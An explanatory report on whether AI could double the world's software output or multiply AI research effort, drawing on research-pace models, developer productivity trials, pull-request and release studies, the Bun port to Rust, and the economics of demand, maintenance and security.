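# Could AI double the world's software output or multiply AI research effort ten-fold or a thousand-fold?

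## What do doubled software output and multiplied AI research effort mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use their own systems to write code, run tests and help with research, and programmers elsewhere use much the same systems. If AI continues to take over this work, the world could produce more software and put far more effort into improving AI. Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate how large these two effects might become, but their figures are hard to compare because "ten times more" can refer to hours of work, finished products or the speed at which a technology improves.

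The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an explosion might not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

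### Three sizes of acceleration

The smallest of the three increases is a doubling of the world's software output. Software output is the working software that people produce in a given period, valued by its use, such as payroll systems, games, hospital records and washing machine controls. Lines of code and merged changes (edits that a team has accepted into its shared code) are easier to count, but they are only proxies because doubling a program's length does not double its value.

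Ten-fold AI research effort refers only to the work of improving AI systems. Research effort is the combined research labour of humans and AI, measured in equivalents of today's researchers. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers has ten-fold effort if its AI systems do as much useful research as 9,000 more researchers would. People also say "ten times" when they mean that AI progress runs ten times as fast. That is a much stronger claim, and on one common assumption, progress that fast takes a hundred times the effort.

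The chips that already exist could be enough to multiply AI research effort a thousand-fold. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, puts the number of human researchers at the frontier of AI at probably under 10,000, so a thousand times that would be up to ten million. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on the computing power it has today. They divide the amount of text its chips could generate in a day by the amount a model generates while doing one researcher's day of work. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts at research and need no more computing power to run than present ones.

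*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate that research effort in general grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. At that rate, it would take about 55 years to grow ten-fold and about 164 years to grow a thousand-fold.

### Time saved, output, effort and pace

Suppose a bakery buys a machine that kneads dough in five minutes, a task that took a baker thirty. The time saved on the task is twenty-five minutes. Output per worker is the number of loaves per baker per day, and it won't rise if the oven was already full. Suppose the bakery also employs people to test new recipes. Its research effort is the number of testers, including machines that do the same job, each counted as the number of testers whose work it does. The pace of progress is how quickly the bread gets better. Ten testers won't improve it ten times as fast as one if three of them try the same idea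 on the same night.

The gap between time saved and output is wide in office work too. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey that asked workers how generative AI had changed both their working time and their output on particular tasks. The correlation between the two answers was 0.008, effectively zero. People estimate both numbers poorly, and noisy estimates pull any correlation towards zero, so the survey does not prove that the saved hours were wasted. But it gives no support for inferring a rise in output directly from time saved.

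Part of the explanation may be that some of the saved time has only moved from writing to checking, or from the writer to whoever finds the mistake later. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, contrasts a "stopwatch" view, which times one task with and without the tool, with a "ledger" view, which compares two whole workflows up to the point where somebody uses the result. In Lijo's model, a worker who trusts the AI too much by a factor m looks faster in the stopwatch view but loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes in the ledger view, where κ is the mean time to find an error when there is one. If κ is ten minutes and m is three, the hidden loss is about nine minutes.

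In software teams, the same problem appears as a queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) opens with the example of a team that adopts a coding assistant and generates code faster, but incidents rise and senior engineers spend more of their time reading and correcting code that had looked fine. The senior engineers' attention limited the team's output, as the oven limited the bakery's.

Total effort depends on the number of workers as well as the output of each. A tool that makes each researcher 30% more productive raises total effort by 30% if the number of staff stays the same. An AI system that can do the whole job adds workers instead, as many as the available chips can run. In an example from 80,000 Hours, models work as well as a mid-level engineer, and existing data centres could run enough of them to give every frontier researcher the equivalent of about 100 assistants. How much faster AI would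 then improve depends on how research works.

### How AI research works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI research as a cycle that runs from research questions and experiment design to implementing, testing and refining new systems. For example, a researcher thinks of a better way to choose the text a model learns from, and someone writes the code. The team trains one small model with the change and one without it, compares them, and tries to work out whether the difference would hold in a full-size model. Ideas that pass go into a training run, the long computation that produces a new large model. These runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

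The cycle needs people for ideas and judgement, and AI systems for a growing share of the labour. It also needs experimental compute for trial runs and inference compute to run trained models, including AI researchers. More inference compute means more copies at work. Cunningham and colleagues treat all of these as inputs to finding better methods. They treat data (the text, images and practice problems from which models learn) and the compute for the big training run as inputs to turning a better method into a more capable model. The distinction matters because a shortage of one input can hold up the rest. A laboratory with a million AI researchers but no spare chips for experiments could not test their ideas.

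### The research equation

Economists often describe technological progress with a short equation, a form of a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI, leaving out shortages of compute and data for simplicity:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. It can be measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. In a simple example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by this measure. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the improvement in A per unit of time, and E is research effort.

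The exponent λ (lambda) stands for what extra effort is worth when everyone works at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the improvement; if it is lower, each addition counts for less. The exponent β (beta) stands for how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software quality, and this is the pace of AI progress:

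(dA/dt) / A = A^(−β) E^λ

If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, so constant effort produces a constant growth rate. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate unless effort rises.

If E rises ten-fold and everything else stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 10^λ. With λ at 0.5, that factor is the square root of ten, about 3.2, and a thousand-fold increase in effort raises the pace about 32-fold. With λ at 1, the pace rises in proportion to effort. Effort and pace need separate names because they can rise by different amounts. With λ at 0.5, for example, a laboratory that wants ten times the pace needs a hundred times the effort.

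Nobody knows λ well. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) derives a value of 0.5 from a mathematical model in which each researcher either adds something new or catches up with what others have found. Adding researchers moves the frontier faster, but they then spend more of their time catching up, so the speed of progress grows only with the square root of their number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for technology in general. Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates for three subfields of AI research and get 1.40, which would mean that additional researchers make one another more productive.

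| λ | Source of the value | Pace at 10 times the effort | Pace at 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 5.6 times | 178 times |
| 1 | Extra effort counts in full | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.40 | Chan and colleagues | 25 times | about 16,000 times |

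The bottom right-hand figure is not credible as a forecast, and Chan and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt it. The underlying estimates come from years in which compute grew along with the workforce, so the effect of adding people, as measured by λ, probably includes some of the effect of adding chips. Economists have also tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year, and a formula that fits a 4% rise in effort may be badly wrong for a rise of 100,000%.

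All these figures describe only the moment after effort jumps. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 1, and software efficiency is initially doubling every 4.5 months, the recent rate that Chan and colleagues use. Ten-fold effort then makes progress 3.2 times as fast. If effort stays at its new level, progress slows to its original pace once software efficiency has risen 3.2-fold, which takes between four and five months. With AI labour, however, better software also means more or better AI researchers, so E grows along with A. Progress then keeps speeding up only if λ is larger than β.

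### A thousand researchers, or one who is a thousand times faster

A laboratory could multiply its research effort a thousand-fold by running a thousand copies of one researcher, or by running a single researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast. Either way it gets a thousand researcher-years of thought in one calendar year, but the two arrangements would lead to different discoveries. The fast researcher can use what it learned from all its earlier attempts when choosing the next one. The copies all start from the same knowledge, so many of them will have the same idea unless somebody divides up the work.

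The economist Phil Trammell, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), contrasts research with ordinary production. Twice the labour, machines and land can always make twice as many goods by repeating the same process, but a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. In Trammell's example, a factory that builds robots will not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they must find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Copies of an AI system have one advantage over human staff, because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, but the number that can usefully work at once is still finite.

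In one small experiment, tripling the number of AI-written papers came with faster progress but only slightly better results. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated "laboratories" of AI agents worked in parallel, shared their papers, and wrote 120 of them. Their best method reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for one laboratory that worked alone and wrote 40 papers. The three laboratories reached given levels of accuracy in less elapsed time, but they sometimes ran near-identical experiments before they could see one another's results. The test used early-2025 agents on a single problem, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

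The gain from faster thinking is also limited, because experiments still take time. If everything in a laboratory ran a thousand times as fast, including the chips, a year's progress would take under nine hours, whatever the value of λ. But AI researchers would speed up the thinking and not the experiments. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine a mind that runs sixty times as fast as a person's. To that mind, a three-month training run would seem to last fifteen years. If thinking takes up half of each round of research, even instant thinking only doubles the pace, unless the researcher also finds ways to learn from fewer or shorter experiments.

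In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the combined effect of researchers' number, quality and speed by imagining three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 staff and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 staff, none of them above today's median, and one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 staff, all world-class, and fifty years. The fifty years represent AI researchers who think fifty times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland judge that NormalCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp, and argue that anyone who agrees should expect a similar jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about twenty times as fast as NormalCorp.

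AutomatedCorp puts in 2,500 times as many researcher-years as NormalCorp, but even these two writers, who expect a large acceleration, estimate that it would progress only twenty times as fast. They discount head count most heavily. They raise the fifty-fold increase in staff to a power of roughly 0.3, which makes it worth a factor of about three. If the factors multiply, faster thinking and better researchers together account for the remaining factor of six. None of these figures is measured. The estimate of twenty rests on a feeling about how badly SlowCorp would do, and a reader who thinks a week with all those chips would be nearly as good as a year has no reason to accept it.

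## How much has AI raised software output so far?

AI has raised the amount of code that programmers write far more than the amount of finished software. In a study of more than 100,000 developers, those who adopted the full range of AI coding tools recorded 180% more code changes but published only 30% more releases, and new apps attracted no more total use than before. One company doubled its merged code changes in ten months, but nobody has yet shown a doubling of software output as valued by its use. These data end by spring 2026, and newer AI models may do better.

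### Time per task

The early trials timed programmers on small, self-contained tasks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) tested whether GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as programmers type, helped them write a simple web server faster. Trials on isolated tasks found speed-ups of 21–56%, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Professional work is often harder to speed up because new code has to fit into a large existing program.

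*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

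The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is reasonable evidence that AI slowed these developers down, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The developers lost some of the time correcting the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output, according to ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?*. They also knew their projects so well that the tools, which lacked that background, helped little. A newcomer to the same code might have gained more. The models were also improving quickly, and one participant recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that later models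 could do vastly more with less guidance than those available in February.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero.

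METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged other developers from taking part. Task times had also become difficult to measure, since some developers worked on something else while an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) did the job.

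METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, raises the overall speed-up from 6% to about 20% by adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using values deliberately chosen to lean high. To double output per hour, a tool would have to halve the time per task.

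### Merged changes

A company can measure its merged changes without asking anyone to work without AI. He and colleagues studied a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer told the engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

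The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The full sample covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests since January 2024, during which time the available models advanced as far as Claude Opus 4.6.

AI may not have caused all of that rise, because other things at the company changed in the same months. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. In their main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using the tools and kept rising as their use grew. The later rise is harder to attribute to AI, because people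 who produce more code for other reasons also build up more use of AI.

The estimate also depends on the statistical method. Two alternatives, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly count a gain that grows with use as a general change over time. That is plausible, but the company did not assign the tools at random, so its data cannot show whether they are right.

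Most of the evidence suggests that the target did not lead developers to pad their pull request count by, for example, splitting one change into three. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired mistakes that AI introduced, but He and colleagues could not check this. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than ten-fold.

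Other companies report smaller gains. In a study cited by He and colleagues, 16,223 Microsoft engineers produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, but they may also have had the most code to write in those weeks.

The widest sample comes from Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who used records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that they followed more than 700 companies with over 700,000 employees from 2021 to March 2026, and compared each company before and after it adopted AI agents. Lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which teams completed whole features did not change by a statistically significant amount. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that Chen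 and Stratton also found no change in the size or complexity of the tasks, which makes it less likely that teams were finishing the same number of larger features.

Jellyfish itself gives a more favorable figure. It claims that its top AI adopters merge twice as many pull requests as low adopters, according to TechRadar's *AI coding tools are now the default*. But this compares different companies, and the top adopters may have been more productive before they had AI. Chen and Stratton's before-and-after comparison is better evidence of AI's effect, although many of the companies had adopted agents only recently and were still learning how to use them.

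### Releases and use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. The study covers three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished pull request (a proposed set of code changes).

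The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They avoided matches from the same year because many apparent non-users now use AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools.

| What the developer produces | Level after adoption, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
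| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by comparing adopters with their matches before adoption, when the two groups followed similar trends, and by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Counting releases is also an imperfect measure of output because some releases contain more than others. The 30% figure applies only to developers who adopted the tools, so it would overstate the effect on all developers if many others had not.

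Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the additional software. They counted new programs on the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and measured use by the number of ratings or downloads. The number of new programs has increased since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new programs in their first three months did not go up on any of the four, and a larger share of new programs failed to reach even a modest audience.

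This is the closest anyone has come to measuring software output by its use, but it leaves out a lot, because app stores do not carry the programs that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. If AI helped a hospital fix its appointment system, the improvement would not appear in the ratings or the downloads.

### Why the gain shrinks on the way to the user

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which software passes through a series of stages, and each stage combines what arrives from the one before with further effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and the human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then rises by a factor G:

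G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, measures how heavily the next stage depends on incoming work rather than its own effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is near zero, the scarcer of the two limits the stage's output.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If θ were 0.8, unlimited code would raise it by 71%. Any further stages would each reduce the gain again.

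The estimate of 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the shrinking gains, so it is not separate evidence that people are the bottleneck. The gains would also shrink if AI mostly added code of little value. The formula also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but a company can move people from writing code to checking it. Chen and Stratton found some movement of this kind, with the share of employees who review code rising by 14% after companies adopted agents.

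A queue still formed, and the average time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49% in the sample. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, and reviewers wrote 35% more comments on each request. By March 2026, 80% of the companies had some form of AI review, but it produced only 23% of the review comments, according to Infobae.

The company with the doubling target came to rely much more on AI review. Its number of pull requests more than tripled, while its number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. But this measure misses slower damage,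 such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify a year later.

Human review has also become less common in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted requests was lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a minority of very active people. Among "fleet operators", a group with notably low review rates, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

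Automated tests can take over some of this checking, but a change that passes them may still not be good enough to merge. Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR (2026) studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects in which AI systems earn a point for each solution that passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

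The maintainers would have refused about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some did not fix the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR also showed the maintainers human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, and the estimate of one half allows for this. The models had a single attempt, with no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would. They might have produced acceptable work with feedback, but somebody would have had to ask for the corrections and check them.

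New code must also work with existing code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer collections also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not fully explain the difference. Much of the world's working software is old, and gains measured on new projects may not carry over to it.

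After code is merged, people still have to agree to launch it, check that it is secure and legal, install it and deal with whatever goes wrong. Evidence on these steps comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell tools for them. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 practitioners, 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. Gupta (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis*, reports that 87% of developers in a survey of more than 1,500 people by the software company Atlassian said AI helped them ship work faster, but only 28% noticed less friction in their daily work. The share who claimed to save at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. METR's first trial is a reason not to take any of these self-reports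 at face value.

Demand may be the hardest limit to remove with better tools. People have limited time for apps, and a tenth shopping-list app mostly competes with the other nine. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps lack users because the apps are poor or because people take time to find them. If people are still finding them, use could catch up.

### The port of Bun

Much less of the gain may be lost when a good automatic check already exists. The best-documented example is Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for around $165,000.

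Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and tried them on three files. After that, one copy of Claude translated each file and at least two others checked it for mistakes. He watched the process and changed the instructions when it went wrong. The first problem came within minutes, when several copies began to interfere with one another's work. He thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. If he is right, AI cut the human time roughly a hundred-fold.

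That estimate is Sumner's own, and he has a stake in the result because Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. The port was also unusually well suited to AI, because the old program defined what the new one had to do and Bun already had a test suite, with more than a million checks, that worked in either language. A team building a new product has no finished version to compare it with. So the port is good evidence that AI can translate a large, well-tested program very quickly, but it isn't much of a guide to programming in general.

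Bun's users got much the same program with fewer faults, not three engineer-years' worth of new software. Sumner lists 128 bugs that the port fixed and 19 that it introduced, which the team has since repaired. In one test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. These are real improvements, but Sumner says the team would never have done the port by hand, so the labour it would have taken is a poor measure of its value.

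The new version took longer to release than to write. The team merged it on 14 May 2026. Sumner says that Claude Code has run on it since a 17 June release, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this on his own computer. When Willison checked on 19 July, 66 days after the merge, Bun's latest regular release was still the 12 May version, written in Zig.

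## Could AI double the world's software output, and what would change if it did?

AI could double the world's software output, but that would take larger gains than those seen so far. Developers who adopted the full range of AI coding tools published about 30% more releases. If all the world's developers did the same, output would rise by less than a third. The rest would have to come from better tools, or from programs that AI agents write for people who cannot program. Doubling software output would probably add only 1% to 3% to the size of the economy.

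### From one developer to the whole world

Estimates of the number of developers differ by almost a factor of two. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) puts it at 48.4 million, while Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* puts it at 27 million. Amateurs account for part of the gap. Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* reports that 36.5 million of the 47 million people SlashData counted at the start of 2025 were professionals.

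Evans Data estimates that more than 17 million of the 27 million developers it counts, or 63%, use AI in their work. The estimate is undated, and the share has probably risen since.

Businesses in general use AI much less. The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and in September 2023 only 3.7% reported using AI, according to Employ America, a policy research group. The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Some of the rise may come from a change in the question. The Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

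Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in a separate survey of individuals, about 41% said they used generative AI for work. All these figures include businesses such as restaurants and building firms, so they understate adoption among companies that sell software.

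Adoption also varies by country. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a trained classifier to tell AI-written functions (small, self-contained blocks of code) from human ones in public Python projects. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of US developers' new Python functions, compared with 24% in Germany, 23% in France, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The Chinese figure may be off because many programmers there use a different website from the one studied, and all six figures predate the spread of coding agents.

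The same study suggests that such shares overstate gains in output. When AI wrote 30% of a developer's functions, the developer made only 2.4% more commits, an estimate the team later raised to 3.6%. Most of the AI's code apparently replaced code the developer would have written anyway.

How much could output rise if AI took over more of the job? Suppose AI does a fraction s of a developer's work in no time at all, and the rest takes as long as before. Output per hour then rises by a factor of

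1 / (1 − s)

If AI removes a third of the work, output rises to at most 1.5 times its current level. To double output, AI would have to remove half of all working time, including time spent on meetings, design and review. At the company whose technology chief demanded a doubling, the best estimate of AI's own effect was a 1.46-fold rise in merged changes. By the same arithmetic, AI would produce that rise by removing just under a third of the work.

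Using AI always takes some time or money, and its output needs checking. If AI removes half the work but checking takes a tenth of the original working time, output rises to 1.67 times its old level instead of doubling. If AI speeds up only 70% of the work, it has to make that part 3.5 times as fast to double total output.

The world's software output also depends on who adopts AI. If the producers of a share p of the world's software adopt AI and multiply their output by g, total output becomes 1 − p + pg times what it was. If adopters produced half the world's software before adopting it, they have to triple their output to double the total.

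| Adopters' share of the world's software | Increase in their output needed to double the total |
|---|---|
| 25% | 5 times |
| 50% | 3 times |
| 63% | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 2.25 times |
| 100% | 2 times |

If 63% of developers have adopted AI, as Evans Data's figure suggests, and each adopter produces 30% more, the world's software output would rise by 19%. This assumes that adopters and other developers would otherwise be equally productive. Adopters may well produce more than their share, since large companies are ahead in using AI, but even universal adoption would raise output by only 30%.

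Output can also double without AI because more people write software. Bilic Arar reports that the number of developers rose by half between early 2022 and early 2025, though growth slowed to 10% in the final year. At 10% a year, the number would double in a little over seven years. Anyone who claims that AI has doubled the world's software output therefore has to compare it with what the growing workforce would have produced without AI.

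### Software that no developer would have written

AI agents can also write programs for people who cannot program. A shop owner might ask an agent for a tool that compares deliveries with orders, or a teacher might ask for a quiz that adapts to each pupil. Nobody would have hired a developer for either job. An agent could also make repairs and improvements that a software team never had time for.

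If all existing developers produced 30% more, these other sources would have to supply another 70% of today's output for the total to double. On SlashData's count, that is the work of about 34 million developers. If it were spread over 500 million people, each would have to obtain, every year, software as useful as what an average developer makes in about 17 working days.

An agent can write a small program in minutes, but the programs also have to be useful. Thousands of people often use a developer's work, while only one class uses the teacher's quiz. And if the shop owner didn't hire a developer for $10,000, the tool was probably worth less than that to the shop. An agent that does the job for $100 makes it worthwhile to write every program worth between $100 and $10,000. A thousand tools worth $500 each add as much value as one system worth $500,000.

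Exceptions include people who would have paid a developer but could not find one, or who could not explain what they wanted until they had a rough version to try. Their programs might be worth a great deal. The app store data show little sign of this so far, but they do not cover private tools, which non-programmers are most likely to make.

The cost of running the models could also limit the use of agents. According to figures from Bun's creator, the AI translation of Bun cost about $55,000 for each year of an engineer's work that it replaced. At that price, the work of 34 million developers would cost about $1.9 trillion a year. By comparison, Daniotti and colleagues estimate that US employers spend $400–600 billion a year on wages for coding tasks. Bun was also an unusually easy case. The price of AI work may fall a lot, but until it does, buyers will mostly use agents for jobs where they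 expect to earn the money back.

### Demand, upkeep and trust

Cheaper production doubles output only if people want twice as much software. The price elasticity of demand, written ε (epsilon), is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If developers become g times as productive and competition cuts prices in proportion, people buy g^ε times as much software, and producing it takes g^(ε − 1) times as much labour.

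| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Output if productivity doubles | Developers' labour if productivity doubles | Productivity gain needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

The values of ε here are only examples. How much demand responds to price probably differs a lot between kinds of software. A company that has a payroll system won't buy a second one just because the price has halved, but it might want fifty small reporting tools where it now has five.

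Programs that people keep using also need maintenance, so a doubling of software output would last only if AI sped up maintenance as well as building. Suppose a company has twenty developers, and what one developer builds in a year takes a tenth of a developer's time to maintain in each of the next ten years. In the long run, ten developers build and ten maintain. If AI doubles the speed of building but not of maintenance, the flow of new software doubles at first. But the company then has more programs to maintain, and after ten years maintenance takes more than thirteen developers, leaving fewer than seven to build. New software then appears only a third faster than it did before AI.

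Someone also has to decide whether to rely on a program that no person has read. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They told managers, at random, either that the work was standardised or that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers given the second description were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee.

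The managers also attached slightly more importance (0.15 points) to human oversight of complex work. They were stating intentions, and the question was not specifically about software. But if they act on their answers, companies will hand well-specified programs to AI first, and decisions about what a program should do will stay with people for longer.

### What would get cheaper, and what would need protecting

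Custom software would probably fall in price far more than software for the mass market. Suppose a program costs $1 million to write and AI halves that cost. The saving is 50 cents per buyer if a million people buy the program, but $500,000 if one hospital pays for all of it. A mass-market price also covers sales, support and servers, which cheaper coding does not affect.

More organisations could therefore afford programs that fit the way they work. A clinic might replace the spreadsheet that three people update by hand, and a small museum might get a proper catalogue. Old systems would also become cheaper to replace, although AI has so far helped less with old code than with new. Daniotti and colleagues also found that developers who used more AI tried more software libraries (ready-made components) that were new to them, which is consistent with people building things they would not have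 attempted before.

Software teams could work through some of their backlog of bugs and feature requests. Users would notice fewer crashes and fewer missing features, but each fix or addition would tend to matter less than the one before, because teams usually do the most valuable work first.

Security could get worse even if AI writes code as carefully as people do. If the amount of code in use doubles, security flaws per line have to fall by half to keep the total constant. The amount of code may also grow much faster than the amount of useful software, as it did for the developers who adopted the full range of AI tools. Many of the extra lines may never reach a user, but every line that does will need protection.

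Custom software also changes who repairs a flaw. When ten thousand companies use the same payroll program, a single flaw exposes them all, but the vendor can fix it once and send everyone the update. If each company has its own program, an attacker has to work harder to break into all of them, but each company has to find and repair its own mistakes. A small firm whose bookkeeper made the program with an AI agent may not know the program has a flaw.

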